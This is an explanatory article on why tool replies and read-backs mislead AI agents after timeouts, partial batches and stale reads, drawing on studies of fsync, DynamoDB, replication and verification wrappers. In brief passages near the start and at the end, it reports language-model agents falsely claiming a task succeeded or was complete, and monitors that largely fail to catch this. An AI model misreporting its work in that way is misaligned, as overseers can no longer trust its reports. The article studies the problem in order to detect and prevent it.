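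The five models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are well behind current systems, so current models may make a different number of false claims. However, `rm` and `find` behave the same way whichever model calls them. Yang and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the repair, although they froze the detector before writing the last ten task pairs.

### An unsupported argument that the service ignores

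A service can also do something other than what the caller requested. *SilentProbe* (Zongrong Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, written as "vp" and "51,200", returned 28,417 people. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it returned none. With "vp" and the range written as "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no range, because the service had discarded the employee-range filter. All these calls returned a 200 with no error field.

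An empty result may make a careful reader suspicious, but the 160,884 rows look like a good answer even though most of them are for companies outside the requested range.

SilentProbe detects such failures by comparing calls. For each parameter it makes a base call without the parameter, a call with a valid value, and a call with an altered value that a language model might plausibly write. It records the number of results and the identity of the first five rows, then classifies the altered call:

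- If the service or a gateway rejects the call, the failure is open.
- If the result matches that of the valid value, the service understood the variant and nothing is wrong.
- If the result is empty while the valid value returned rows, the failure is silent.
- If the result matches the base call, the service silently dropped the parameter.
- If the result matches neither, the service reinterpreted the value.

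The probe repeats each base call to measure how much a live service's results vary, since one query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042. It also repeats any rejection to confirm it, because one vendor returned a 400, the code for a malformed request, when callers sent requests too fast. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 parameters because even a valid value made no difference to the results. The service may always discard some of these parameters, which would make the measured rate of silent failure too low.

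The researchers scored 219 altered calls across 27 vendors. All 111 invalid calls whose constraint appeared in the service's published schema in machine-checkable form, such as a list of permitted values, failed openly. When only a sentence in the documentation stated the constraint, 44 of 61 invalid calls failed silently. These totals exclude variants that the service interpreted correctly.

All the calls passed through Monid, a gateway that checks requests against the published schema before forwarding them, so it can enforce only the constraints that the schema declares. It can reject "vice_president" if the schema lists the permitted values, but if the schema declares the field only as text, the request is valid and the vendor receives a term it doesn't use. The gateway's 113 rejections all named the offending parameter and its legal values, while the vendors' 14 rejections all gave the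 same uninformative line about invalid input.

Li and colleagues reasonably present the gateway as the mechanism behind their result rather than a flaw in the method, but it limits what they can conclude. The gateway produced 110 of the 111 open errors, and those requests never reached a vendor. The experiment shows that a validator catches what a schema states, but it provides almost no evidence on whether vendors enforce their own schemas when an agent calls them directly. The sample also consisted of cheap, read-only services, and the researchers are affiliated with Monid.

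Public interface documentation often lacks machine-checkable constraints. Li and colleagues audited 2,501 published interface descriptions containing 721,320 parameters and found such constraints on only 15.2% of the parameters. Many of the rest may be free text that needs none, but 40.1% of the documents stated at least one constraint only in prose. Moving the permitted values into the schema worked well in their test. For one parameter whose description gave a single example, silent failures fell from 88 of 88 calls to 0 of 89.

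A mechanical probe can miss the error when an agent sends a less specific request than the user made. One car-listing service's documentation lists only "used or new" as options for a car's condition, though the service also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 calls and received plausible but wrong listings. The requests and replies were all valid, so finding the error requires knowing what the user wanted.

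SilentProbe did not test writes, where a service that ignores arguments could do more damage. Suppose a refund tool pays back the whole order when no amount is given. If the agent misspells the name of the amount field, a service that ignores unknown fields would refund the full price and return "success". In a side test of undeclared parameters, four of five services ignored the extra field and one rejected it. If an agent searches to check whether an earlier write took effect, a silent empty result can also look like proof that the write is missing.

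### An acknowledgement before the data is durable

A service can truthfully report a change and then lose it. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory and copies it to disk later. A program that needs the data to survive a power cut must call *fsync*, which forces the data to disk before returning. If the service reports success before fsync has succeeded, a power cut may still erase the change.

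*Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (Rebello, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tests what five widely used storage programs do when fsync fails. In the tests, Redis, a key-value store, used its most cautious setting, which calls fsync after every operation. Redis didn't check whether the call had succeeded and returned a success reply either way. Because Redis serves reads from its own memory, a query straight after the write would show the new value and appear to confirm that the write had worked. After a restart that also cleared the operating system's cache, the key could be missing or have its old value.

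PostgreSQL, a relational database, lost data because it relied on a false success reply from the operating system. It records changes in a log before copying them to its table files, then calls fsync on those files and discards the old part of the log. When fsync failed, PostgreSQL called it again. The Linux file systems had already marked the unwritten data as clean, so the second call had nothing to write and returned success. PostgreSQL then discarded the part of the log it needed to recover the data. According to Rebello and colleagues, it had used fsync incorrectly for 20 years. The developers then changed it to crash and rebuild from the log after a failed fsync, and the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* lists similar changes in MySQL and MongoDB.

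A system can also report an error on the wrong call. When the ext4 file system journals both data and metadata, the first fsync can succeed even though a block is later lost, and the next fsync then fails. Someone reading the log would wrongly suspect the later write instead of the damaged one.

These tests show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens. Rebello and colleagues injected single faults through a simulated file system while each program inserted one record, and they used versions of the programs from around 2020. A contributor to the OpenLDAP developers' mailing list disputes the simulated faults, particularly for the LMDB database. That objection concerns the opposite error, where the program reports a failure although the change stands, and it doesn't affect the finding about Redis.

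Newer systems make the same trade deliberately. Jepsen's *NATS 2.12.1* (2025), a fault-injection test of a message-streaming system, found that NATS flushed data to disk every two minutes by default, rather than before acknowledging each message. A single power failure, combined with paused processes or a network break, could therefore erase acknowledged messages. Synadia, the company behind NATS, describes the interval as a choice between performance and durability that the operator can change. Jepsen also found that Bufstream 0.1.0, another streaming system, lost acknowledged writes even in healthy clusters. Version 0.1.3 fixed the problem.

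Lost durability doesn't fit neatly into the five outcome states. If "committed" means that the refund entered the service's working records, *x* = 1 and *ℓ* = 0 in Li's notation: the effect occurred but no longer stands. Repeating the refund would then give *x* = 2 and count as a duplicate, even though only one refund remains in the records. If "committed" means durable, the lost refund was absent all along and repeating it is correct. Anyone keeping an effect ledger has to choose between these definitions.

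### Redelivery

The email in step 3 can go wrong even if its success reply is entirely true. A mail service often puts outgoing messages in an internal queue, from which worker programs take them:

1. The service receives the agent's request and places it in the queue.
2. A worker takes the request and sends the email.
3. The worker crashes before telling the queue that it has finished.
4. The queue, which is designed never to lose a request, delivers it to a second worker.
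5. The second worker sends the email again.

This *redelivery* is caused by a lost acknowledgement one level below the agent's call. The queue retries because it received no acknowledgement. The agent's trace shows one request and one success reply, but the customer has two emails. If the payment service works in the same way, step 2 alone could pay 80 dollars. If the service also carried out step 1, the customer would have 120 dollars, and the trace would still show timeout, success, success.

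The second effect may already be in place when the success reply reaches the agent. Li's remedy for this fault in LIMBO is therefore an idempotency key on the first request. To see how far better information could help, Li tested a recovery policy that knew the true outcome of every request, including those still in flight. It reached exactly-once success in only 87% of runs, because the client cannot prevent redelivery from duplicating a write that has no key.

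Inspecting the final state may not reveal the extra effect either. If the order record has a "customer notified" field, it looks the same after two emails as after one. Zhu and colleagues point out that tests of recovery methods also have to check the history of effects, because the final state can be correct even when an irreversible extra action has occurred.

### Why these cases are harder to find in a log

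A checker can find every timeout in a trace and treat those calls as uncertain. But a false success reply looks the same as a true one, so the checker can't tell which calls to doubt. If it treated every success as uncertain, it could hardly ever reach a verdict. In the refund trace, if the success reply in step 2 is reliable and complete, the customer received 40 or 80 dollars, depending on step 1. Once we allow for false success replies and redelivery, the total could also be zero, or 120 dollars or more.

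Yang and colleagues tested two ways of detecting false claims of success from the text of a log, and neither worked well. The first was a trained classifier. When it flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, it caught 6 of the 34 false claims made with closed input, where flagging at random would have caught three or four. The second was a monitor that compares each tool result with patterns from successful runs. It issued warnings in 8 of the 34 false successes (24%) and in 57 of the 225 control runs (25%), in which no question had to be answered before the action, so its warnings were almost no help in identifying false claims.

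Most of the facts needed to spot a false success reply are not in the trace. A reader needs to know, for example, that the harness closes program input, which makes a success reply from `rm -i` doubtful, or that a service acknowledges writes before saving them to disk, so a crash could lose them. Yang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks fix and report the input connection. In their tests, switching from closed input to a terminal moved one model from seventh to third place among eight.

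### What would make a success reply stronger evidence

Three additions to a reply would narrow the possibilities.

| Addition to the reply | What it helps to exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A settled status, such as "paid" as opposed to "accepted" | A queued request that the service later refuses | A wrong status, a record lost in a crash, a second delivery |
| An identifier that the caller can look up later | A skipped action, and a record that later disappeared | An identifier issued on acceptance, a lookup answered from memory, a second record under another identifier |
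| A count of changed records | A skipped action (zero) and a dropped filter (too many) | Whether these were the right records, whether the change is durable, whether a second delivery changed more |

A final status can be wrong if the service that computes it is faulty. Jepsen tested Orkes Conductor, a platform that runs multi-step workflows, and found that it could mark acknowledged workflows as completed without executing them. It could also abandon or lose them. Version 5.5.6 fixed all three faults.

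An identifier is useful only if someone looks up the record it refers to. Its main advantage is that a person reading the trace can do this too, long after the agent has finished. If the service issues the identifier as soon as it accepts the request, however, having an identifier does not show whether the payment was made, and the reader has to check the record.

A count is useful only if the caller knows what number to expect. The shop expects one refund, so a count of zero would reveal a skipped payment. For a search with an unknown number of matches, 160,884 looks as plausible as 28,417. The scope of the count also matters. If a request is delivered twice, "one refund created by this request" can be true of each delivery. A count of all refunds now on the order would reveal an earlier duplicate, but it would miss the refund from step 1 if that request were still waiting in the payment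 service's queue.

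## Batches and compound calls that complete in part

One tool call can request many changes, and some of them may take effect while others don't. How much the caller then knows depends on how the call ended:

- The service replies and lists what became of each item.
- The connection breaks or the service crashes before any reply to the batch arrives.
- One tool makes several writes internally, some of them fail, and the reply describes only the call as a whole.

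Suppose the shop's agent makes one call to add 40 dollars of store credit to each of five customer records, A to E. The service adds the credit every time it processes an item, so a customer whose item is processed twice gets 80 dollars.

### Replies that report on each item

DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), accepts up to 25 puts and deletes in one call. A put writes a whole record, replacing any earlier version. According to AWS's *batch-write-item*, each put or delete is atomic, meaning that it happens completely or not at all, but a batch can complete in part. If the table exceeds its capacity or an internal error occurs, DynamoDB returns the failed operations in a field named `UnprocessedItems`. This field has the same format as the request, so a program can resend it unchanged. AWS recommends repeating this, with longer pauses each time, until the field is empty.

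AWS's *BatchWriteItem*, the reference for an older version of the call, gives an example with two puts and a delete. Both puts worked and the delete failed. Shortened, the reply reads as follows, where "Reply" is the name of a table:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
{"UnprocessedItems": {"Reply": [{"DeleteRequest": ...}]}}
```

DynamoDB returns an error for the whole batch if it could not process even one item because of capacity limits, or if the batch breaks a rule, for instance by including the same record twice. In both cases nothing has changed, so the caller can be more certain of the outcome after one of these errors than after a 200.

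SQS, a message queue also run by AWS, takes up to ten messages per call and lists successes as well as failures. The caller gives each message an `Id`, which the reply uses to report its result. AWS's *SendMessageBatch* shows a reply in which two messages succeeded and the list of failures is empty. With one failure, a reply in the same format would be:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
{"Successful": [{"Id": "A", "MessageId": "..."}],
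 "Failed": [{"Id": "B", "SenderFault": false, "Code": "..."}]}
```

The AWS documentation for *send_message_batch* advises callers to check for errors even when the status code is 200. A message in the "Successful" list has entered the queue, but a consumer may not have acted on it yet.

HTTP also has a status code meant for mixed results. Dusseault (2007), in *RFC 4918 WebDAV*, defines 207 Multi-Status as part of an extension for managing files on a web server. A server may send a 207 after success, partial success or failure, so the client has to read the body. In one example, a client copies a folder, but a locked subfolder at the destination blocks part of the copy:

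```
HTTP/1.1 207 Multi-Status
<href>/othercontainer/R2/</href>
<status>HTTP/1.1 423 Locked</status>
```

Most of the folder arrived, but the reply lists only R2. Under the standard, servers should leave out the successes and also the contents of R2, which failed because R2 did. A file missing from the list may therefore have arrived or not, and only someone who knows the folder's structure can tell which. In another example, a client asks to change two properties of a page and also gets a 207, but this operation is all-or-nothing and neither property changed.

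### What a single success field loses

A trace may keep none of this detail. Suppose the credit service reports that it credited A, B and D but not C and E. The tool's author has to set the Model Context Protocol's error flag to true or false, and neither value fits. If the flag indicates success, the agent may email all five customers, and if it indicates failure, the agent may repeat the whole batch and give A, B and D another 40 dollars. The agent can respond correctly only if the text of the tool's result also lists which customers were credited and which were not.

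Apple's software for mounting WebDAV folders made this mistake with the 207 code, according to *webdavfs does not correctly interpret 207 Multistatus response*, a user's 2010 bug report on Open Radar. One function treated every status code beginning with 2 as a complete success. When a server refused a lock and explained why in a 207 reply, the client assumed the lock was granted and then could not find the lock's identifier in the reply.

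A tool that handles the reply correctly can still hide detail. If it runs AWS's recommended loop internally, the trace contains one call even though DynamoDB received several. If the tool gives up after the third round, the trace may contain only a single "failed" for a batch that is nearly complete.

### Counting the possible results

When no reply arrives, the caller has to consider every possible result. If the service handles *n* items in order and is interrupted, the first *k* items are done and the rest are not, where *k* can be anything from 0 to *n*. That gives *n* + 1 possible results. If the service handles the items in parallel or in an unknown order, any subset may be done, which gives 2ⁿ possible results. DynamoDB works in parallel, so an interrupted batch of 25 has 33,554,432 possible results, compared with 26 for a service that works in order.

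Both counts apply only if each item is atomic and the service has stopped working on the batch. The smaller count also requires the service to stop at the first failure. WebDAV's copy operation is supposed to continue with other files after an error, and a service that does this can leave failed items anywhere in the batch, even if it processes them in order. An all-or-nothing batch has only two possible results, whatever its size. WebDAV's lock operation works this way, locking either a whole folder tree or none of it.

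For the five customer records, the table gives the number of results that remain possible after different observations, provided that the observations are accurate.

| What the caller observes | In order, stopping at the interruption | In any order |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 6 | 32 |
| Total store credit rose by 120 dollars | 1 (A, B and C) | 10 |
| D has the credit | 2 | 16 |
| D has the credit and B does not | 0 | 8 |

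The zero in the last row means that if the caller sees D credited but not B, either the service doesn't apply the credits in order or one of the reads was out of date.

Checking also takes fewer reads when the caller knows the order of the batch. To find where an ordered batch of five records stopped, the caller can read C, the middle record, and then a record in whichever half is still in doubt. This takes at most three reads, and a batch of 25 takes at most five. Without a known order, the caller may have to read every record.

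### Heuristic outcomes

The caller of a compound tool may not even know *n*. For example, a tool that activates a customer might create a record, set its status and send a welcome message, then return one word for all three steps. Engineers who build transaction managers, which coordinate a change across several databases, have older terms for such results.

The usual method is *two-phase commit*. A coordinator first asks each database whether it can commit its part, and if all agree, it tells them to go ahead. A database that has agreed but hears nothing more must wait with its records locked. Some databases eventually stop waiting and decide on their own, and engineers call this a *heuristic* decision. Red Hat's *About Heuristic Outcomes* distinguishes four results:

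| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Heuristic rollback | The commit failed because some or all databases had undone their part. |
| Heuristic commit | The coordinator tried to undo the change, but all the databases had committed. |
| Heuristic mixed | Some databases committed and others undid their part. |
| Heuristic hazard | Some results are unknown, and the known ones are all commits or all rollbacks. |

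If each of the five customer records were in its own database, "A has the credit and B does not" would be a mixed outcome. It would break the rule that all five changes happen or none does, whatever happened to the other three records. "A, B and C have the credit and nobody knows about D and E" would be a hazard. Nobody could yet tell whether the rule was broken, because the changes to D and E may also have gone through.

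Red Hat attributes heuristic outcomes mostly to hardware and communication failures during the second phase, and says a person usually has to resolve these outcomes. An agent's batch often has less protection, because nobody asked the services to prepare and no coordinator has a list of the participants.

### A wrapper that checks before it retries

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested whether software around the tool can handle these cases for the model. They call a tool atomic if its reply faithfully describes the change in the world, and they simulated four ways a tool can fail to be atomic.

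| Failure mode | What happens | Probability at low, medium and high fault levels |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server has started or finished the action, but the agent gets no reply. | 5%, 20%, 35% |
| Delayed visibility | The change is in place, but a read returns the old state. | 5%, 15%, 25% |
| Partial success | Only some of the writes take effect, possibly with a 200 reply. | 3%, 10%, 15% |
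| Stale conflict | The action fails because another process has changed the data since the agent last read it. | 2%, 5%, 10% |

The agents had two tasks. The first was to create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. The second was to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark that record as recorded. Every agent ran on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

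The wrapper handles a call as follows:

1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a success or a definite failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then runs a read-only check written for that action. The check returns true, false or unknown.
4. On "true" the wrapper reports success, and on "false" it sends the request again with the same key. On "unknown" it goes round again if its limit allows.
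5. When it reaches the limit, it reports failure.

The check has to cover a record's content as well as its existence. For the invoice, it compares the number and the amount, because a half-written row would pass a check that only looked for a row.

The wrapper accepts a success reply without checking it, so the published algorithm would miss a partial success that arrives with a 200. It also reports an outcome that is still unknown at the limit as "failure", without telling the model that the outcome is uncertain. The study allowed one retry, and the algorithm as published reports failure after that retry without checking the reply. The code that produced the results may differ.

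Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for 300 runs in all. The other method was an agent that retried directly.

| Task and fault level | Task success: direct retry | Task success: wrapper | Duplicate effects: direct retry | Duplicate effects: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
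| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in every row. For the customer task, the reduction was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold at the low fault level (*p* = 0.0502) and the medium one (*p* = 0.0622), although Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, who report these values, call the reduction significant in all settings. The difference in task success is significant only for the customer task at the high fault level.

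"Task success" here is a weaker standard than exactly-once success. The success formula given for the customer task checks the customer's status and activation time but doesn't count welcome messages. At the high fault level, the wrapped agent succeeded in every customer run but produced duplicate effects in 20% of them. By Li's definition, at most 80% of the wrapped agent's runs could count as exactly-once successes, compared with at most 28% for direct retry.

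A separate experiment on the customer task compared the wrapper with a version that checks but never retries. The check-only version did slightly better, with about 80% success and 20% duplicates. The full wrapper had about 72% success and 28% duplicates, and direct retry had about 58% and 42%. So most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding unnecessary retries.

It is hard to say how much an ordinary agent would gain from checking, because the prompt told the direct-retry agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The study supports the claim that checking beats blind repetition in this setting, but it used one model, two tasks, a simulator and handwritten checks, so the percentages may not carry over to other models or services.

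### Repeating only the missing items

An agent can repair an interrupted batch by checking which items completed and resending the rest. This works only if the check finds exactly the items that the service has finished or will still finish from the original request. Any of those items that the check misses will run twice, and any item that it wrongly includes will never run.

Suppose the service credited A, B, C and D, but an out-of-date read shows only A and B. The agent resends C, D and E. C and D have now been credited twice and have 80 dollars each, but a check that only confirms all five customers have credit would pass. The same thing happens if the read is current but the service is still working through the original batch.

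A list of failures from the service is better evidence than reading the items back, if the list is complete. But when the agent resends the failed items in a second, smaller batch, that reply can also get lost, which leaves the agent with the same problem for fewer items.

Repeating an item does less harm if the operation sets a value instead of adding to it. A DynamoDB put leaves the same record however often it runs, but a repeat overwrites any change someone else made in between. A condition on the put would prevent this, but the batch call doesn't accept conditions on individual puts.

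### Undoing a partial batch

The agent could instead undo the finished items and start again, but each undo is another write and can fail in the same ways. The delete that failed in AWS's example was meant to remove a row labelled as an accident, and a heuristic commit is also a failed undo. On a WebDAV server, a client has to delete a half-copied folder to remove it. If a file inside is locked, the server keeps that file and the folders above it and may return another 207.

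Suppose A, B and C have the store credit and the agent sends a batch to reverse all three. If this batch times out and the service can process the reversals in any order, any combination of the three may have completed, which gives eight possible results. If the original batch is still running, D may receive credit after the reversals have finished. Even if every reversal works and the agent then credits all five customers again, the service has credited A, B and C twice, so the run does not count as an exactly-once success.

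## Reading back the state, and why an empty result can mislead

After a timeout, the obvious next step is a *read-back*, a query to check whether the effect is there. Suppose the shop's agent asks the payment service for all refunds on the order and gets an empty list. This doesn't establish that the refund in step 1 failed or that it is safe to send it again, because the list may come from an out-of-date copy of the records, or the payment service may still carry out the request.

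### Why a read can return old data

Most large services keep several copies of their data, called *replicas*, on different machines and often in different cities. If one machine fails, another can take over, and a reader can use whichever copy is nearest. But every change has to reach every replica. A service can make the writer wait until all the replicas have the change, which is slow and blocks writes whenever one replica is unreachable. Or it can confirm the write early and update the other replicas in the background, so some reads return old data for a while.

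A service that confirms early usually offers *eventual consistency*. This guarantees that all reads will eventually return the latest value if nobody makes further changes, but it sets no limit on how long that takes.

How often reads miss a change depends partly on the number of replicas (*N*), the number that must store a write before the service confirms it (*W*), and the number that must respond before a read returns (*R*). If *R* + *W* > *N*, the replicas that respond to a read always include at least one with the latest confirmed write. With three replicas, *W* = 2 and *R* = 2 satisfies this condition. With *W* = 1 and *R* = 1, the replica that responds to the query may not be the one that stored the refund. If replicas never copied changes to each other and each read went to one at random, reads would miss the write two-thirds of the time.

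Caches and search indexes cause the same problem. A cache keeps recent answers, and a service often updates its search index separately from its main records, so both can be out of date even if the records are current.

Some services add a *read-your-writes* guarantee, under which a client always sees its own earlier changes, though other clients may not. They often do this by sending a client's reads to the same server as its writes. An agent could then lose the guarantee if its harness reconnects to another server, or if a second agent checks the result.

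### An empty list before and after the payment

Li's model combines all these delays into the visibility lag, the time before a committed effect shows up in reads. Suppose the payment service's refund list lags by 120 seconds. The harness sends the refund request at second 0 and stops waiting at second 30. The table shows what the agent would see in three cases.

| Second of the read | The request vanished | The refund committed at second 5, but the network lost the reply | The refund commits at second 90 |
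|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Empty list, no refund | Empty list, customer already paid | Empty list, no refund yet |
| 100 | Empty list, no refund | Empty list, customer already paid | Empty list, customer already paid |
| 130 | Empty list, no refund | Refund listed | Empty list, customer already paid |
| 215 | Empty list, no refund | Refund listed | Refund listed |

At second 40, the list is empty in all three cases. An agent that repeats the refund now will pay the right amount only if the original request was lost. If the original refund is due to commit at second 90, the empty list is accurate, and a read with no lag would also have been empty. This is why Li's impossibility result for late commits holds even without a lag. By second 100, the customer has the money in that case too, but the list is still empty because of the lag.

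A fixed lag is a simplification. Two reads in a row may reach different replicas, so the first can show the refund and the second an empty list. Some services prevent this by guaranteeing *monotonic reads*, which means a client never sees older data than it has already seen. Without that guarantee, an agent that sees a refund disappear should not assume it was cancelled.

### What a read can establish

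If the list shows a 40-dollar refund, a refund of that size exists on the order, or did 120 seconds ago. The agent's own request may not have produced it, since a colleague could have issued it by hand for an earlier complaint about the same order. If the agent mistakes that refund for its own, it will email the customer without paying what the shop still owes.

The agent could count the refunds before it starts and look for an increase, but the first count can be out of date too. If the colleague issued the refund one minute before the agent started, the list would show no refunds at first and one refund a minute or so later. The agent would then wrongly conclude that it had issued the refund itself.

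An empty list has more possible explanations:

- The service never carried out the request.
- The refund has committed, but reads don't show it yet.
- The request is still in flight.
- The refund committed and somebody has since reversed it.
- The refund is there, but the query doesn't match it.

A small mistake can cause the last case. LIMBO's search tools return a record only if it contains every search term, so an agent that adds one wrong word will not find an email it sent.

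Reading the list of refunds can more easily prove that an agent broke the rule "exactly one refund" than that it followed it. If the list shows two refunds and only the agent has issued any, the agent has broken the rule, and nothing later can change that. If it shows one, a second may still be in progress or not yet visible.

### Asking about the order and asking about the request

Zhu and colleagues distinguish queries about the current state, such as "How many refunds does this order have?", from queries about one attempt, such as "What became of request 7?"

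An attempt query avoids confusion with a colleague's refund because the answer concerns only one request. The answer can also be "pending", so the agent knows the request may still take effect, whereas a state query would return an empty list. However, the agent needs an identifier it knew before the timeout, because any identifier the service issued was in the missing reply. "No such request" isn't a final answer either, because the request may still be on its way to the service.

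The agent's goal usually concerns the state. If request 7 succeeded and a colleague then reversed the refund, the attempt query correctly returns "succeeded" although the customer no longer has the money. Zhu and colleagues therefore record with each observation whether it concerns the state or an attempt. They record separately whether the observation is final, because a service can report the correct number of refunds while an older request is still waiting.

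### Measurements of stale reads

In *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012) estimated how long eventual consistency takes in practice. Their measure, *t-visibility*, is the probability that a read starting *t* seconds after a write commits will return that write or a newer one. They modelled databases that send each write to every replica and confirm it after the first *W* acknowledgements. A read is stale if the first *R* replicas to answer all received the query before they received the write.

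They simulated this race using message delays fitted to production statistics from LinkedIn and Yammer. They also simulated replicas in distant data centres. The table gives their results for three replicas with *R* = *W* = 1.

| Simulated system | Up-to-date reads immediately after commit | Wait for 99.9% up-to-date reads |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 97.4% | 1.85 milliseconds |
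| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 milliseconds |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 milliseconds |
| Distant data centres | 33% | 113 milliseconds |

Immediately after a commit, read-backs succeed much more often on Yammer's system than on LinkedIn's disks. But Yammer's system needs a wait 30 times as long to reach 99.9% success, because a small share of its writes were very slow. The immediate success rate is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent should wait before trusting an empty result.

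These figures are simulated, and Yammer ran its system with *R* = *W* = 2, which prevents this kind of staleness in normal operation. The model seems sound. When Bailis and colleagues injected delays into a real three-server Cassandra database, their predictions of *t*-visibility had a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points. But they didn't model crashed machines or broken networks.

*Existential Consistency* (Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2015) measured how often reads at Facebook were stale, meaning that they returned an old value after a newer write had completed. Over 12 days in August 2015, the researchers logged more than 2.7 billion requests to one in every million objects in TAO, the system that stores Facebook's social graph. They found 3,399 stale reads out of 937 million (0.00036%) for vertices, such as users and posts, and 9,831 out of 1,818 million (0.00054%) for edges,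 such as "likes". Both counts are slightly low because the researchers ignored any case that a clock error of 35 milliseconds could explain.

An agent can't use these percentages as the chance that its read-back will be stale. Only about one in 450 requests to vertices in the trace was a write, so most reads were of objects that nobody had just changed. An agent reads back straight after a write, when stale data is most likely. Facebook also usually sends a user's reads to the same group of caches as the user's writes, and only 519 of the stale vertex reads missed a write made through the same group.

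Read-backs also tend to happen when a service is in trouble, because timeouts are more common then. Facebook's monitoring showed that after an incident delayed cache updates, about 10% of requests for photo comments could return different values depending on which cache answered. In *Consistency across Read-Optimized Online Stores at Facebook*, Shi, Pruett and colleagues describe FlightTracker, a later system that gives users a read-your-writes guarantee, though eventual consistency remained the baseline for everything else.

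### What services guarantee today

An agent needs to know what its service guarantees, which often depends on the call it uses. Stripe, a payment company, warns developers not to use its search function to look for data they have just written. New data is normally searchable in under a minute, but may take longer during an outage. Data in Sigma, Stripe's reporting tool, is about three hours behind the payment system, according to Stripe's *Data freshness*. An agent that looked for a refund in Sigma ten minutes after a timeout would find nothing, whether or not the refund had gone through.

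Chargebee's *Read consistency* describes a similar split at a subscription billing service. A call that retrieves one record reflects every write completed before the request, but lists and exports may miss a recent write. If a call to create a record times out, the agent may not have the identifier it needs to retrieve that record, because the identifier may have been in the missing reply. The agent then has to search the list, which may omit the record even if it was created. An agent that was changing an existing subscription already has the identifier and can retrieve the record directly.

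Gunathilake explains in *DynamoDB Eventually vs Strongly Consistent Reads* that reads from Amazon's DynamoDB may return an older version of a record by default. If the caller sets `ConsistentRead` to true, the read includes all earlier successful writes but uses twice as much read capacity. This option isn't available for global secondary indexes, which find records by a field other than the table's main key. If a shop's refund table uses the order number as its key, an agent can request a current result for an order, but not for a customer's refunds looked up through such an index.

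These guarantees apply only to completed writes, so none of them covers a refund request that is still waiting in a queue.

### Keeping every state that fits the evidence

A single read is rarely enough to determine the outcome, so an agent has to combine several observations. Zhu and colleagues built a controller that tracks every state consistent with its observations. Each state includes which effects exist, which requests are in flight and what reads can already show.

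Let *B*ₜ be the set at time *t*, *a*ₜ the agent's next action and *o*ₜ₊₁ the observation that follows. The controller updates the set as follows:

*B*ₜ₊₁ = { *f*(*s*, *a*ₜ) : *s* ∈ *B*ₜ and obs(*s*, *a*ₜ) = *o*ₜ₊₁ }

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, including the effects of any waiting requests that commit in the meantime, and obs(*s*, *a*) is the reply the agent would receive. The controller computes obs(*s*, *a*) for each possible state, discards the states for which it doesn't match the actual reply, and applies *f* to the rest.

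In the timeline above, the set starts with three states. The empty lists at seconds 40 and 100 don't eliminate any of them, because the list would be empty at those times in all three. Another empty list at second 130 rules out a commit at second 5, and one at second 215 rules out a commit at second 90. That leaves only the state in which the request vanished.

The controller also gives each state a weight, which it uses to choose among safe actions. A low weight never removes a state from the set. If an observation contradicts every state, the controller reports an error instead of picking the closest match.

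### Safe actions and certified completion

The controller can query, write, wait, undo an earlier effect or hand the task to a person. Before each action, an *admissibility check* works out the action's result in every state in the set, including the effects of requests still in flight. It rejects the action if the result would add a violation in any of those states. Violations include duplicate effects, unauthorised effects and steps carried out before the steps they depend on.

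At second 130, the set still contains the state in which the refund committed at second 90 but is not yet visible. The controller would therefore reject a second refund, even if that state had a weight of only 1%. It could still wait or query again if the task's time and cost limits allowed.

The controller issues a *completion certificate* only if every state in the set meets the goal within those limits. The goal must also hold after each accepted request takes effect, not only after the last one. For example, if a pending reversal took effect before a pending refund, the final total would be correct, but the customer would be without the money in between.

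If a service gives no limit on how late a request can commit, the controller marks the delay as unknown and withholds the certificate while that mark remains. This doesn't overcome Li's impossibility result, since the task stays unfinished or is handed to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the handover include the known effects, the unresolved possibilities and the actions still permitted.

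### How much the planning advice helped

Zhu and colleagues first tested five fixed strategies, without a language model, on 37 simulated cases. A strategy that stopped immediately earned 2 certificates. A planner that searched several steps ahead earned 28, as did three simpler strategies, including one that followed fixed rules for checking and waiting. Each of these four met the goal in 30 cases, but earned no certificate in two of them. In one, the effect had happened but the service offered no query that could confirm it. In the other, the service carried out the request after the agent's authority had expired.

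Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, were then given 29 of the cases. Under "evidence prompting", the prompt contained the task and the observations. Under "planning advice", it also contained the planner's recommended next action. In both conditions, the model could make up to eight proposals per run, and the same admissibility check screened each one.

| Result over 58 runs per condition | Evidence prompting | Planning advice |
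|---|---|---|
| Certified completions | 9 | 30 |
| Goal met at the deadline | 15 | 33 |
| Proposals made | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals rejected | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The last two rows overlap. With planning advice, the models earned a certificate in 21 cases where they didn't with evidence prompting, and the reverse never happened (*p* = 0.0078 in the preregistered test). In four runs per condition, the task already qualified for a certificate before the model did anything. Without those runs, the models earned certificates in 5 of 54 runs with evidence prompting and 26 of 54 with advice.

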